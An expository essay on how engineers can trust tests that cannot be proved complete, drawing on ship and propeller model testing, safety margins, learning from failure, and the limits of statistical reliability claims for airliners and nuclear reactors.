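Missile engineers had no wartime flights to compare with their tests, but most engineers can see how their designs perform in use, and they usually perform well. Kettles boil water, elevators stop at the right floor, and new bridges carry traffic on the day they open. If nobody can show that a test includes everything that matters, this success needs an explanation.

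Two historians of technology have answered the sociologists by pointing out that most engineering works. According to Downer, Walter Vincenti argued in a 1990 book that engineering is a practical discipline, concerned more with "utility" than with "truth," and that the puzzles that occupy sociologists rarely prevent it from achieving its aims. Edward Constant made much the same point in 1999, writing that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer sees "undeniable merit" in this argument and cites pocket supercomputers and rockets that land on barges as further examples of engineering that works.

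Vincenti was an aeronautical engineer before he became a historian. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), he explains that scientists and engineers both run experiments and develop theories, but scientists do so to gain knowledge, while engineers ultimately want to design, make or operate something.

Engineers' own experiments fit this description. In *Engineering Laboratory Experiments*, Zwart (2022) examined the experiments in more than 200 student projects at Delft University of Technology and sorted them into eight types, only one of which tests hypotheses. Another type tests what he calls means-end knowledge, which is advice of the form "to achieve goal G in context C, take action A." An engineer can follow such advice without knowing why it works.

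But an engineer has to know whether the next job still belongs to context C. Colt's knew how to build a rifle that worked with the older powder, and this knowledge was useful until the Army changed the powder. A preference for usefulness therefore doesn't remove the problem of relevance. To explain why most engineering works, Vincenti and Constant need to say how engineers can be useful without proof. Good answers include physical theory, safety margins and the repair of designs that fail.

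### Physics shortens the list

Suppose an engineer wants to know the resistance on an object moving through water or air, but can afford to test only a small copy. With dimensional analysis, the engineer can work out from units alone which combinations of quantities can govern the resistance. A physical law cannot depend on whether people measure in feet or meters, so engineers can always write it in terms of dimensionless numbers, which are ratios whose units cancel.

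Taylor begins his 1925 lecture, *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*, by listing seven quantities: the resistance *R*, the object's speed *V* and size *L*, the fluid's density *ρ*, viscosity *μ* (roughly, its stickiness) and compressibility, and gravity *g*. All seven can be expressed in three units, those of mass, length and time, which leaves four dimensionless numbers (seven minus three).

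To find the one that contains resistance, multiply *R* by unknown powers of the size, density and speed, *L*ᵃ*ρ*ᵇ*V*ᶜ, and choose the powers so that every unit cancels. Resistance is a force, with units of mass × length ÷ time². Density is mass ÷ length³, and speed is length ÷ time. This gives three equations:

- for mass, *b* + 1 = 0
- for length, *a* − 3*b* + *c* + 1 = 0
- for time, −*c* − 2 = 0

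So *b* is −1, *c* is −2 and *a* is −2, and the number is *R* ÷ (*ρL*²*V*²). The same procedure gives the other three, shown here in their usual modern form.

| Number | Formula | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance coefficient | *R* ÷ (*ρL*²*V*²) | The result the engineer wants |
| Reynolds number | *ρVL* ÷ *μ* | Friction and turbulence |
| Mach number | *V* ÷ speed of sound | Compression of the fluid |
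| Froude number | *V* ÷ √(*gL*) | Waves on the surface |

A model can differ from the full-size object in size, speed and fluid and still have the same resistance coefficient, as long as it has the same shape and the same three ratios, the Reynolds, Mach and Froude numbers. The engineer can then calculate the full-size resistance from the model's. Engineers call two such flows similar. Goodman complained that similarity means nothing until someone says in what respect. Here the relevant respects, which follow from physics, are shape and these three numbers.

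A model in the same fluid can't match all three numbers. Matching the Reynolds number requires keeping *V* × *L* fixed, matching the Mach number requires keeping *V* fixed, and matching the Froude number requires keeping *V*² ÷ *L* fixed. As Taylor points out, these conditions rule out any change of size or speed. Models would be worthless if all the quantities on his list mattered in practice, so engineers who use them have to decide which number they can neglect.

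### A ship at one twenty-fifth scale

For example, a ship might be 125 meters long and travel at 10 meters per second, or about 19 knots, and its model might be 5 meters long. The ship meets resistance because it makes waves and because water rubs along its hull. Its speed is so far below the speed of sound in water that compression doesn't matter.

To make the right waves, the model needs the same Froude number as the ship. Since it is 25 times shorter than the ship, it must travel √25 = 5 times more slowly, at 2 meters per second. To have the right friction, it needs the same Reynolds number as the ship, so it must travel 25 times faster than the ship, at 250 meters per second, or about 560 miles per hour. The engineer can't do both. At 2 meters per second, the model's Reynolds number is only 1/125 of the ship's. A different liquid could make up for this if its viscosity divided by its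 density were 1/125 of water's, but even for mercury that ratio is about a ninth of water's.

The English engineer William Froude found a way around the difficulty in the early 1870s, when he built a long tank in his garden at Torquay with the Admiralty's help. He treated waves and friction as two separate resistances that simply add up, and proceeded as follows:

1. Tow the model at the speed that gives the right waves, and measure its total resistance.
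2. Calculate the model's friction from separate tests on flat surfaces, and subtract it.
3. Scale up what is left, which is mostly due to waves. Resistance grows with *L*²*V*², so the factor is 25² × 5² = 15,625.
4. Calculate the friction of the full-size ship, and add it back.

Suppose, using invented but realistic figures, that the model's total resistance is 45 newtons, of which 29 are friction. The remaining 16 newtons scale up to 250,000. The ship's friction is about 224,000 newtons, roughly half of what scaling up the model's friction the same way would give. The predicted total is 474,000 newtons. If Froude had just multiplied the model's total by 15,625, he would have predicted about 703,000 newtons, nearly 50% too high.

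Froude's method assumes that waves and friction hardly affect each other, and that a flat surface can stand in for a curved hull. Taylor also notes that Froude measured friction on fairly small surfaces at low speeds, and that naval architects would have liked larger experiments. He says the methods were not exact, but were ultimately justified because full-size ships performed much as they predicted. So Froude used theory to decide which tests to run and how to combine the results, but shipbuilders trusted his predictions because of that agreement.

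### What the list leaves out

For airplanes, Taylor dropped different numbers. He ignored the Froude number because an aircraft makes no surface waves, and the Mach number because airplanes in 1925 flew well below the speed of sound, which left the Reynolds number. He admitted that his original list might be incomplete, and that he could have added the nature of the object's surface or the size of the eddies in the wind tunnel. But engineers could match only one number if they were to benefit from models at all, and viscosity seemed the best choice. Full-scale performance would show whether the choice was wise.

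The weak point of dimensional analysis is that it cannot reveal a missing variable. Someone has to include viscosity among the variables before the analysis can produce the Reynolds number. Engineers still have to judge what matters, but they only have to judge a handful of physical quantities instead of everything in the world, which is a great improvement.

Even the Reynolds number alone was hard to match. In ordinary air, a model at one-twentieth scale needs a wind twenty times as fast as the real airplane flies. That wind would have been faster than sound, so the compression that Taylor had set aside would have mattered. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government's research body, instead built a tunnel that could compress the air to 20 atmospheres. The air was then twenty times as dense, which made up for the model's smaller size, so the tunnel could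 run at flying speed. The results for three types of wing were regular enough to persuade Taylor that he could ignore other factors for the airplanes of his day. He warned, however, that engineers could not safely extend results from ordinary tunnels to much larger Reynolds numbers.

Ship propellers had already exposed a different kind of gap. When a propeller spins fast enough, the pressure on its blades falls so low that pockets of vapor form in the water. Taylor says the usual law of comparison between model and ship fails during this process, called cavitation. His seven quantities don't include the pressure at which water turns to vapor.

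Vincenti encountered a missing variable himself. Between 1946 and 1948 he ran a supersonic wind tunnel at NACA's Ames laboratory in California. Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had recently calculated the drag of triangular wings whose thickest part formed a ridge. His calculations, which treated the air as frictionless, predicted that a wing with its ridge near the front would have less drag than one with its ridge farther back.

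Vincenti and his colleagues tested two six-inch models at about one and a half times the speed of sound. One had its ridge 20% of the way back, and the other had its ridge at the middle. To their surprise, the wing with the forward ridge had more drag. They suspected friction. The thin layer of air next to a wing can flow smoothly or turbulently, and a turbulent layer causes much more friction and dries a wet surface faster. So they coated the wings with a liquid that was mainly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck only where the surface was still wet.

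The powder showed smooth flow over about a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge and about three quarters of the other wing. Moving the ridge forward had reduced pressure drag, as Puckett calculated, but it had also made more of the flow turbulent, and the extra friction outweighed the gain.

Both sides could use this story. A respected theory ranked two designs in the wrong order because it left out air friction, which every engineer knew existed. But a fairly small experiment exposed the error, and researchers used a coat of glycerin to explain it. Applying the tunnel result to a full-size wing also required a projection, because where the flow turns turbulent depends partly on the Reynolds number, which would normally be much higher for a full-size wing than for a six-inch model. Vincenti claimed only that the results were useful mainly for showing where engineers needed more research.

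### Propellers in the tunnel and in the air

A better way to judge the reply is to find out how wrong a useful test was. William Durand and Everett Lesley's propeller tests provide an answer. Painter (2023) recounts in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* that they tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, varying the blade shape step by step, and that aircraft engineers used their data for many years. Their work is also one of the five case studies in Vincenti's 1990 book, which explores what engineers know and how they learn it, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti*.

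Designers could not simply have calculated what they needed. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* calls the state of the necessary corrections "far from satisfactory."

*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) compared the tunnel results with results from real flights. In the summer of 1924, Lesley supervised flights in Virginia with five full-size propellers on a VE-7 airplane. Durand supervised tests in California on models of the same propellers, about three feet across, mounted in front of a model of the middle of the airplane.

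The full-size propellers produced 6% to 10% more thrust and absorbed 6% to 10% more engine power than the models predicted. Their efficiency, the share of engine power that becomes useful work, was generally within 3% of the models'. Efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, so if the predictions for both thrust and power are 8% too low, the errors cancel.

A designer could therefore rely on the models to choose the most efficient propeller, as long as the candidates differed by clearly more than 3%. The models were less reliable for matching a propeller to an engine. The power a propeller absorbs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so if it needs 8% more power than expected, the engine will turn about 2.5% more slowly than planned.

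The flights weren't a perfect standard either. Durand and Lesley had no instrument to measure thrust in the air, so they calculated it from the airplane's weight, drag and angle of flight. They knew the angle only to within half a degree, which could make the thrust wrong by up to 17 pounds, or 4% in some cases. The engine also seems to have lost about 3.5% of its power during the program. To measure the airplane's drag, the pilots glided with the propeller turning at the speed at which it should produce no thrust, and the investigators took that speed from a model test. The flights that were supposed to check the models therefore relied partly on a model, although the correction was small.

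Still, they considered the gap too large and too regular to be a measurement error. They thought it might come from the larger Reynolds number in flight or from the tilt of the propeller as the airplane changed its angle. They did not know which, but designers could use the data anyway. This case supports Vincenti better than any general remark that things work, because the mismatch was measured and designers could tolerate it.

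### Leaving room for error

Designers can tolerate a mismatch between tests and real use if they leave a large enough margin. An engine with 15% more power than the airplane needs will still be adequate if the propeller absorbs 8% more than expected, whatever the reason.

Engineers often express this room as a factor of safety, the load at which a part breaks divided by the greatest load they expect in use. Suppose a hoist cable breaks at 5,000 kilograms in the laboratory and its owner never lifts more than 1,000, so its factor of safety is 5. Over the years, rust weakens the cable by 30%, to 3,500 kilograms. If an operator then jerks the load and doubles the force on the cable to 2,000, it still holds. With a factor of 2, the cable would have started at 2,000 kilograms, weakened to 1,400 and snapped.

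The laboratory test included neither rust nor jerking, and the engineer need not have thought of either, as long as their combined effect, 2 ÷ 0.7 or about 2.9, is less than the margin of 5. A margin therefore deals with the problem of relevance more directly than further tests could. The engineer no longer tries to show that the test matches use, and relies on the weaker claim that the mismatch is not too large.

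A margin can protect against a kind of failure the designer never considered. Suppose a part's fatigue life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the stress on it. If the designer halves the stress just to make the part stronger, its fatigue life also becomes 2⁵ = 32 times as long.

Generous margins do not by themselves solve the problem, since the Comet crashed despite a margin that looked generous. De Havilland calculated that the alloy near the window corners could bear 2.3 times the stress of a normal flight. The peak stress that engineers estimated after the crashes lowers this factor to 1.5, so the company's underestimate of the stress had used up a third of the margin. The rest was too small for thousands of flights, although it was enough for a single one.

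To add a margin, engineers also need to know which change makes a design safer or a test harsher. A stronger cable is safer, but a faster bird isn't always a harsher test of a jet engine. Margins add expense and weight, too. Airliner structures are usually designed to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, because an airplane with the hoist cable's margin would be too heavy to be worth flying. So some of the machines whose failures kill the most people have the smallest margins.

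### Repair after failure

When a safety margin proves too small, something breaks, and engineers can learn from the failure. Constant used the term "recursive practice" for the way engineers repeatedly correct their designs and tests in response to failures in use.

Downer thinks few industries do this as thoroughly as civil aviation. Investigators sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for the cause of one crash, and Boeing collects what it has learned from aircraft in service in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan new airliners. Accidents can lead to changes in tests as well as machines. The FAA, for example, added its core test after Flight 1549.

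The engineer Henry Petroski goes further and treats failure as the main subject of design. Del Frate (2014), in *Failure*, quotes his remark that virtually every calculation an engineer makes in developing a product is a failure calculation. For example, to decide how thick to make a beam, an engineer calculates when it would break. To make such calculations, engineers need to know how things fail. Del Frate says they learn this from failures that others have diagnosed and from watching their own products in service.

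This has a weakness where a design is new, because a catalog of old failures will not contain new modes of failure. Del Frate observes that each new technology brings such modes, and gives the example of electronic devices, whose advanced materials and tiny parts fail in ways that required new methods of investigation.

Repair also removes common faults much sooner than rare ones. Suppose a type of machine has two hidden faults. One causes a breakdown every 1,000 hours on average and the other every 10 million hours. After owners have run their machines for a total of 100,000 hours, the common fault will have appeared about 100 times, and the maker will almost certainly have fixed it. The chance that anyone has seen the rare fault is about 1%. This helps explain why familiar machines seem so dependable, even though they can still contain faults that nobody has seen.

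People also have to notice failures, report them and act on them, which didn't always happen with the M16 or the early 737s. Punishment can make this harder. An ancient Babylonian law, which Del Frate quotes, put a builder to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. Del Frate repeats two engineers' joke that such laws may have slowed progress by reducing the opportunities to learn from failure. Modern engineers risk much less, but may still have reasons to keep quiet about failures.

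### What does the record support?

Constant's remark is compatible with the problem of relevance, because he describes how things turned out and Downer asks what anyone could have known beforehand. A person can cross a frozen lake safely without knowing how thick the ice is. The remark does refute the view that tests are worthless unless they can be proved complete. If that view were right, engineers who relied on unproven tests would fail far more often than they do.

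It is hard to tell how much of engineering's success is due to testing. Soldiers in combat found faults in the M16 that the tests had missed. The Army then plated the rifle's chamber with chrome, made other changes, and kept versions of it for decades. Because this success came after soldiers had found the faults, it is little evidence that the original tests were good, but it is evidence for the whole practice of testing, leaving margins, watching equipment in use, and repairing it.

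Some made-up figures show how misleading the overall record can be. Suppose tests miss a harmful condition of use in 20% of new designs. Margins absorb the effect in three quarters of those cases, and in four fifths of the rest, owners notice the trouble and the maker fixes it before anyone is hurt. The share of designs that end badly is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01

If tests miss something important in one design out of five, margins and repairs can still keep the failure rate down to 1%. An outsider who saw 99% of designs turn out well might then conclude that the tests were 99% reliable. If a maker relied on the tests alone, with no margins and no chance to make repairs, the failure rate would rise from 1% to 20%.

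So the record of ordinary engineering is a poor guide to any field that lacks the rest of that practice. Nuclear missiles are an example, because nobody could have corrected a shared bias and tried again after a war.

The products we use are also a selected sample. Suppose manufacturers launch 100 new designs, of which 60 work well and 40 don't, and withdraw 30 of the bad ones within a few years. Of the 70 designs still on sale, 86% work well. If each good design also sells ten times as many copies as each bad one, about 98% of the items in people's homes work well. So nearly everything people own can work well even if a new design has only a 60% chance of success at launch.

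Constant could answer, correctly, that selection is part of how engineering works. Someone who buys a model of washing machine that has been on sale for ten years can reasonably take comfort from the ones that came before it. But a regulator who has to approve a new design can rely on the record of surviving designs only to the extent that the new one resembles them, and deciding which resemblances matter again requires judgment.

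People also disagree about what counts as working. Del Frate discusses an investigation of car seat belts in which experienced engineers described some release buttons as having failed because the material was damaged, although the damage had not yet stopped the buttons from working. A survey of things that work would presumably have counted those buttons as successes, and for many years it would have counted the Aloha 737 as one too.

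Finally, "most of the time" is a modest standard. It is good enough for washing machines and many other products whose owners lose only time and money when they break. Constant's remark would also be true of airliners if they completed 99.9% of their flights safely, but with 100,000 flights a day, there would be 100 crashes daily. Downer accepts the reply for most engineering but denies that it applies to machines that must almost never fail.

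## Does the reply hold for systems that must almost never fail?

Ultra-high reliability means a required failure rate too low to confirm by testing. The usual example is civil aviation, where the FAA expects each safety-critical system on a new airliner to fail, on average, less than once in a billion flight-hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, don't think the standard is unreasonable. They point out that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and an airliner has many such systems. But it is hard to show that a design meets the standard.

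### Three billion hours without a failure

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even a test of that length would be too short. If a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *λ*, testers need a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

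e^(−*λT*) = 0.05

*λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3

*T* ≈ 3 ÷ *λ*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, *T* is three billion hours. One failure during the test would raise *T* to about 4.7 billion hours.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 820 years to fly three billion hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives a total of 1.969 billion hours for all commercial jet flying since 1959, excluding aircraft built in the former Soviet Union and China. Even if each of those jets had carried one copy of the same part, and the part had never failed, its record would still be about a billion hours short of three billion.

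The result would also apply only to the conditions in which the aircraft had flown. If the valve firm opened and closed its valves in filtered water for three billion hours, it would still learn nothing about how they perform in hard water. Littlewood and Strigini's calculations leave out this difficulty, so their results are a best case.

They also calculate what someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate should expect after a test without failures. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, its chance of running another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. Anyone more confident than that must have had good reasons before the test began.

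Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap in any reasonable time. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used data from an experiment on a small program. As programmers removed the first six faults, the share of inputs that made it fail dropped from 98% to under 0.1%. If this trend continued, the program would fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running.

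### Multiplying instead of testing

Engineers try to get around these limits by adding spares, which they call redundancy. In Downer's example of two independent units, each has a 0.0001 probability of failing, so multiplying gives a 0.00000001 probability that both fail. By the rule of three, engineers could establish the first figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials, but they would need about 300 million to show the second directly.

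Now suppose that 1% of each unit's failures are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which a single event makes both units fail at once. The probability of such a shared failure is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 0.000001, which is about a hundred times the probability that two independent units both fail. Adding a third unit hardly helps if the same events make it fail too.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean on June 24, 1982. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine. If each engine failed independently on one flight in 10,000, all four would fail together on one flight in 10¹⁶. That is about ten million times the number of flights made by all the jets in Boeing's count.

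The engines had all taken in volcanic ash, a possibility nobody in the industry had considered. The aircraft glided down until it left the ash cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed in Jakarta. According to Downer, the industry had thought the failure of all the engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

Spares have also failed together for other reasons.

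| Case | Spares | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|
| British Airways 747, 1982 | Four engines | The same cloud of ash |
| United Airlines DC-10, 1989 | Three hydraulic systems | All lay in the path of fragments from an exploding engine |
| Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Two guidance computers | The same software |

A spare also helps only if people use it correctly. In January 1989, one of the two engines on a British Midland 737 failed near Kegworth in England. The pilots shut down the working one, and the aircraft crashed.

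Engineers can make shared failures rarer by keeping units apart, shielding them and giving each its own power supply. Butler and Finelli think it is reasonable to assume independence for physical faults in hardware separated in this way. It is much harder to show that the assumption is accurate enough. In the example above, shared failures would add less to the total than independent ones only if they made up less than one failure in 10,000. By the rule of three, engineers would have to examine about 30,000 failures without finding a shared one. Each unit fails only once in 10,000 periods, so collecting that many failures would take 300 million periods, the amount of testing they had hoped to avoid.

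A modest test can therefore mislead badly. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

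In the best-known experiment on this question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others.

For example, suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each of two versions fails on a random half of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, both versions would fail on 0.01% of them. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs, fifty times as many. The second version still halves the failure rate. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, likewise concludes that using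 different versions improves reliability somewhat.

### The aviation paradox

If testing can't establish such low failure rates and multiplication can't be trusted to, we would expect regulators to often misjudge how reliable new airliners will be. We would also expect designers to struggle to make airliners this reliable, since they use the same tests and models to look for weaknesses. Yet most modern jetliners turn out about as reliable as the regulators predicted. Downer calls this the aviation paradox.

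His answer is that regulators describe their assessments as deductions from tests and models, but really depend on the history of earlier aircraft. It works like this:

1. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, often for 20 hours a day, and this service experience exposes rare faults that no test revealed.
2. Investigators trace the causes, and engineers correct the designs and the tests, which is Constant's recursive practice.
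3. Manufacturers change a proven design only in small steps, so the old lessons still apply to the next model. Downer calls this design stability.
4. Regulators look at how the earlier systems performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new systems will be about as reliable.

Recursive practice makes aircraft safer, but regulators do not need it to predict how safe an aircraft will be. They could predict the failure rate of a bad design just as well if the design stayed the same and had flown enough.

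Keeping designs stable can delay useful improvements. Electronic flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save weight and therefore fuel, but manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades before putting them into airliners.

The paradox needs some qualification. The standard of a billion hours applies to one system, and a whole aircraft falls well short of it. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) counts 186 aircraft damaged beyond economic repair from 1994 to 2003. Investigators had established the main cause in 136 cases, and in 19 of them it was the airplane. Jets made about 169 million flights in that decade. At roughly two hours a flight, that is one loss caused mainly by the airplane in about 18 million hours.

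If we assume an airliner has 100 systems that could each destroy it, each would account for one loss in 1.8 billion hours, which is comfortably within the standard. If it has only ten, each would account for one in 180 million hours, which is well outside it. So the figures are compatible with Downer's claim as an average over many systems, but they can't confirm the failure rate of any particular system.

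Littlewood and Strigini had already described something close to design stability in 1993. They noted that engineers can build trust in a product by improving it in small steps, because they can compare each redesigned part with the old one. But they added that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. For example, they asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls, and if so, how similar.

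Downer's explanation has the same gap. He reports a finding by the researchers Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation. He replies that engineers' views should not decide what counts as innovative, and that the finding only shows how cautious they are. This reply is not strong, because if anyone can call an innovation small after it has proved safe, no successful aircraft could count against the theory. Long military use might serve as a test of novelty, but fighters and bombers fly in different conditions, and Downer says they are far less reliable.

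### Concorde

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that broke with design stability. It carried passengers at 1,354 miles per hour from 1976 to 2003, and it needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and one crashed near Paris in July 2000. Downer says that Concorde made about 50,000 flights while the Boeing 737 made 232 million over the same period, and that its single accident made Concorde an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary jetliners.

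Boeing's 2004 figures suggest different totals. They list one Concorde loss and a rate of 11.36 losses per million flights, which implies about 88,000 flights. The same calculation gives about 54 million flights for the two oldest 737 models and 46 million for the next three. It doesn't work for the newest models, which had lost no aircraft by then, but they had been in service only since 1998. Downer's 232 million 737 flights would be more than half of the 430 million flights that Boeing counts for all jets. His Concorde figure therefore looks too low and his 737 figure much too high. The 737 still flew over a thousand times as often as Concorde, so he is right that Concorde had very little service experience.

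Whether Concorde was unreliable is less clear. Its loss rate was about seven times the average for all jets, but that figure comes from a single crash, and the day before the crash the rate was zero. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 63 losses per million flights, which includes the all-jet average of 1.65. An airliner with that average rate would have had about a 13% chance of at least one loss in Concorde's 88,000 flights.

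The way Concorde crashed is better evidence for Downer's argument. A tire burst on takeoff, and the debris led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fire. Downer notes that Concorde housed its engines in pairs, which the rules forbid on other jetliners, and that this contributed to the accident. Regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate, and the fleet was grounded for over a year while engineers modified the planes.

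### The 737 MAX

Unlike Concorde, the Boeing 737 MAX seemed to have a stable design. It entered service in 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing fitted larger engines and added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, on each of two aircraft, a false reading from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

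In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had used a simulator to see how pilots would respond if the tail moved when it shouldn't. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it quickly. But Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. In the crashes, the sensor's bad reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to deal with several alarms at once, which the test had not included.

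MCAS also lacked the redundancy it needed. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one at a time.

Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, offer a way to judge how far an old system's safety record applies to its replacement. People can be very confident about a replacement if it has the same parts, does the same job in the same surroundings, and undergoes tests that predicted the old system's behavior well. They should be much less confident if it has new software functions, new technology or different controls. Most replacements fall somewhere in between.

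Holloway and Johnson give the example of anti-lock brakes, which do everything older brakes do and also keep the wheels from locking. Some people argue that drivers who have them brake later and harder, so even an added safety feature can change the conditions of use.

By this standard, the 737's record was evidence for the parts the MAX shared with earlier models, but not for MCAS, a small change that had a large effect. This case doesn't show that updating old designs is generally dangerous. By the end of 2025, Boeing counted two MAX aircraft lost and only one from the rival A320neo family, also an older design with new engines.

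In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer accepts that rules can't settle such matters. Regulators could demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification," but they could never define that term perfectly. The system therefore depended on managers who would choose caution even when it was expensive. He thinks Boeing's managers had become less willing to do so. He cites the MAX crashes, which he attributes to avoidable design shortcomings, and the panel that blew out of another MAX in January 2024, apparently because workers had left out some bolts.

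This may well be true, but it adds a condition to his original explanation. Service experience, recursive practice and design stability now work only if a company has the right culture. An outsider can't easily measure that culture, so a regulator who trusts a new aircraft because it resembles an old one may not notice that the culture has changed.

### What analysis can add

Some specialists think tests and analysis can do more than Downer allows. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

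In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that people often cite their earlier paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Computers had since become much faster, so engineers could run far longer simulated tests. But once sampling error is small, other doubts matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results is correct.

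They still object to the way regulators treat aircraft software. By their summary, which some people called a caricature, the usual standard requires a very low probability of failure and then, because nobody can prove this, accepts another method that isn't sufficient. Good working practices are evidence that a program may have no faults at all, but not direct evidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

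Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a use for this distinction. A designer pairs a complex program with a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Whether the backup has a fault doesn't change from one use to the next. So if both probabilities are known, engineers can multiply the chance that the complex program fails by the chance that the backup has a fault. If the first is one in 10,000 and the second is one in 1,000, the chance that both programs fail on a given use is at most one in ten million. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do.

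This improves on assuming that two programs fail independently. But engineers may be unsure of both probabilities for the same reason, for example because both programs come from one mistaken specification. And a program is perfect only relative to its requirements. Ariane 5's guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced numbers too large for it. Ariane 5's did, so proving that the software met Ariane 4's requirements would not have prevented the failure.

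### Reactors

Nuclear regulators depend much more on such analysis. According to Downer, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

The world had about 400 working power reactors in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since 1954, when the first nuclear plant began supplying a power grid, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours. By the rule of three, that record would rule out accident rates above one in 67 million hours, which is 15 times weaker than the billion-hour standard.

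Reactors also differ from each other far more than jetliners do. Some use pressurized water, some use boiling water, and others use gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to local risks such as earthquakes and floods. As a result, operators can learn less from each other's experience, and the lessons tend to be general. After Fukushima, for example, designers are unlikely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground. Fukushima's safety assessment had treated its generators as independent, but the flood struck them together.

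Even an operating history too short to confirm a very low accident rate can show that the rate is higher than claimed. Downer cites estimates of one serious accident in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. One accident in 3,000 reactor-years is one in about 26 million hours, which is about 38 times the rate allowed by a standard of one in a billion hours.

Nuclear experts often answer that the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima are weak evidence about other designs. Downer replies that the safe operation of other designs must then be equally weak evidence. He is right that experts can't count the years of safe operation and ignore the accidents. But they can discount an accident if they identify a difference between the designs and show that it mattered. Chernobyl's reactor, for example, could gain power as its cooling water boiled, whereas most Western reactors lose power. Three Mile Island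 is harder to discount because its reactor was of the most common type.

Downer assumes that reactors need roughly the same hourly reliability as jetliners, which may be too strict. The NRC's goal is for a reactor to suffer core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years. If serious accidents happen once in 3,000 reactor-years, the industry has missed that goal by a factor of about three, compared with 38 under the jetliner standard. Demonstrating that reactors meet the NRC's goal would take about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, which 400 reactors could complete in 75 years if regulators were willing to count them all together.

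Some requirements within a plant are much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands. The requirement for an earlier plant, Sizewell B, had been no more than once in ten million demands.

The best defense of probabilistic risk assessment is that it helps engineers find weaknesses and rank them. In 1975 a large American study, WASH-1400, drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes while regulators were more concerned with the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved a small leak that the operators misunderstood. A 1978 expert review for the NRC had concluded that the study greatly understated its uncertainties, but that its methods were sound and deserved wider use. A ranking can be useful even if every number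 in it is ten times too low, but it can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

Regulators have also used such calculations to decide which accidents need no planning. Downer recounts that a 1957 government study examined what a major accident would do, but that after WASH-1400, officials treated such accidents as too improbable to consider. American evacuation plans assumed small leaks. At the time of the Fukushima accident, the NRC's fallout models extended only 50 miles from a plant.

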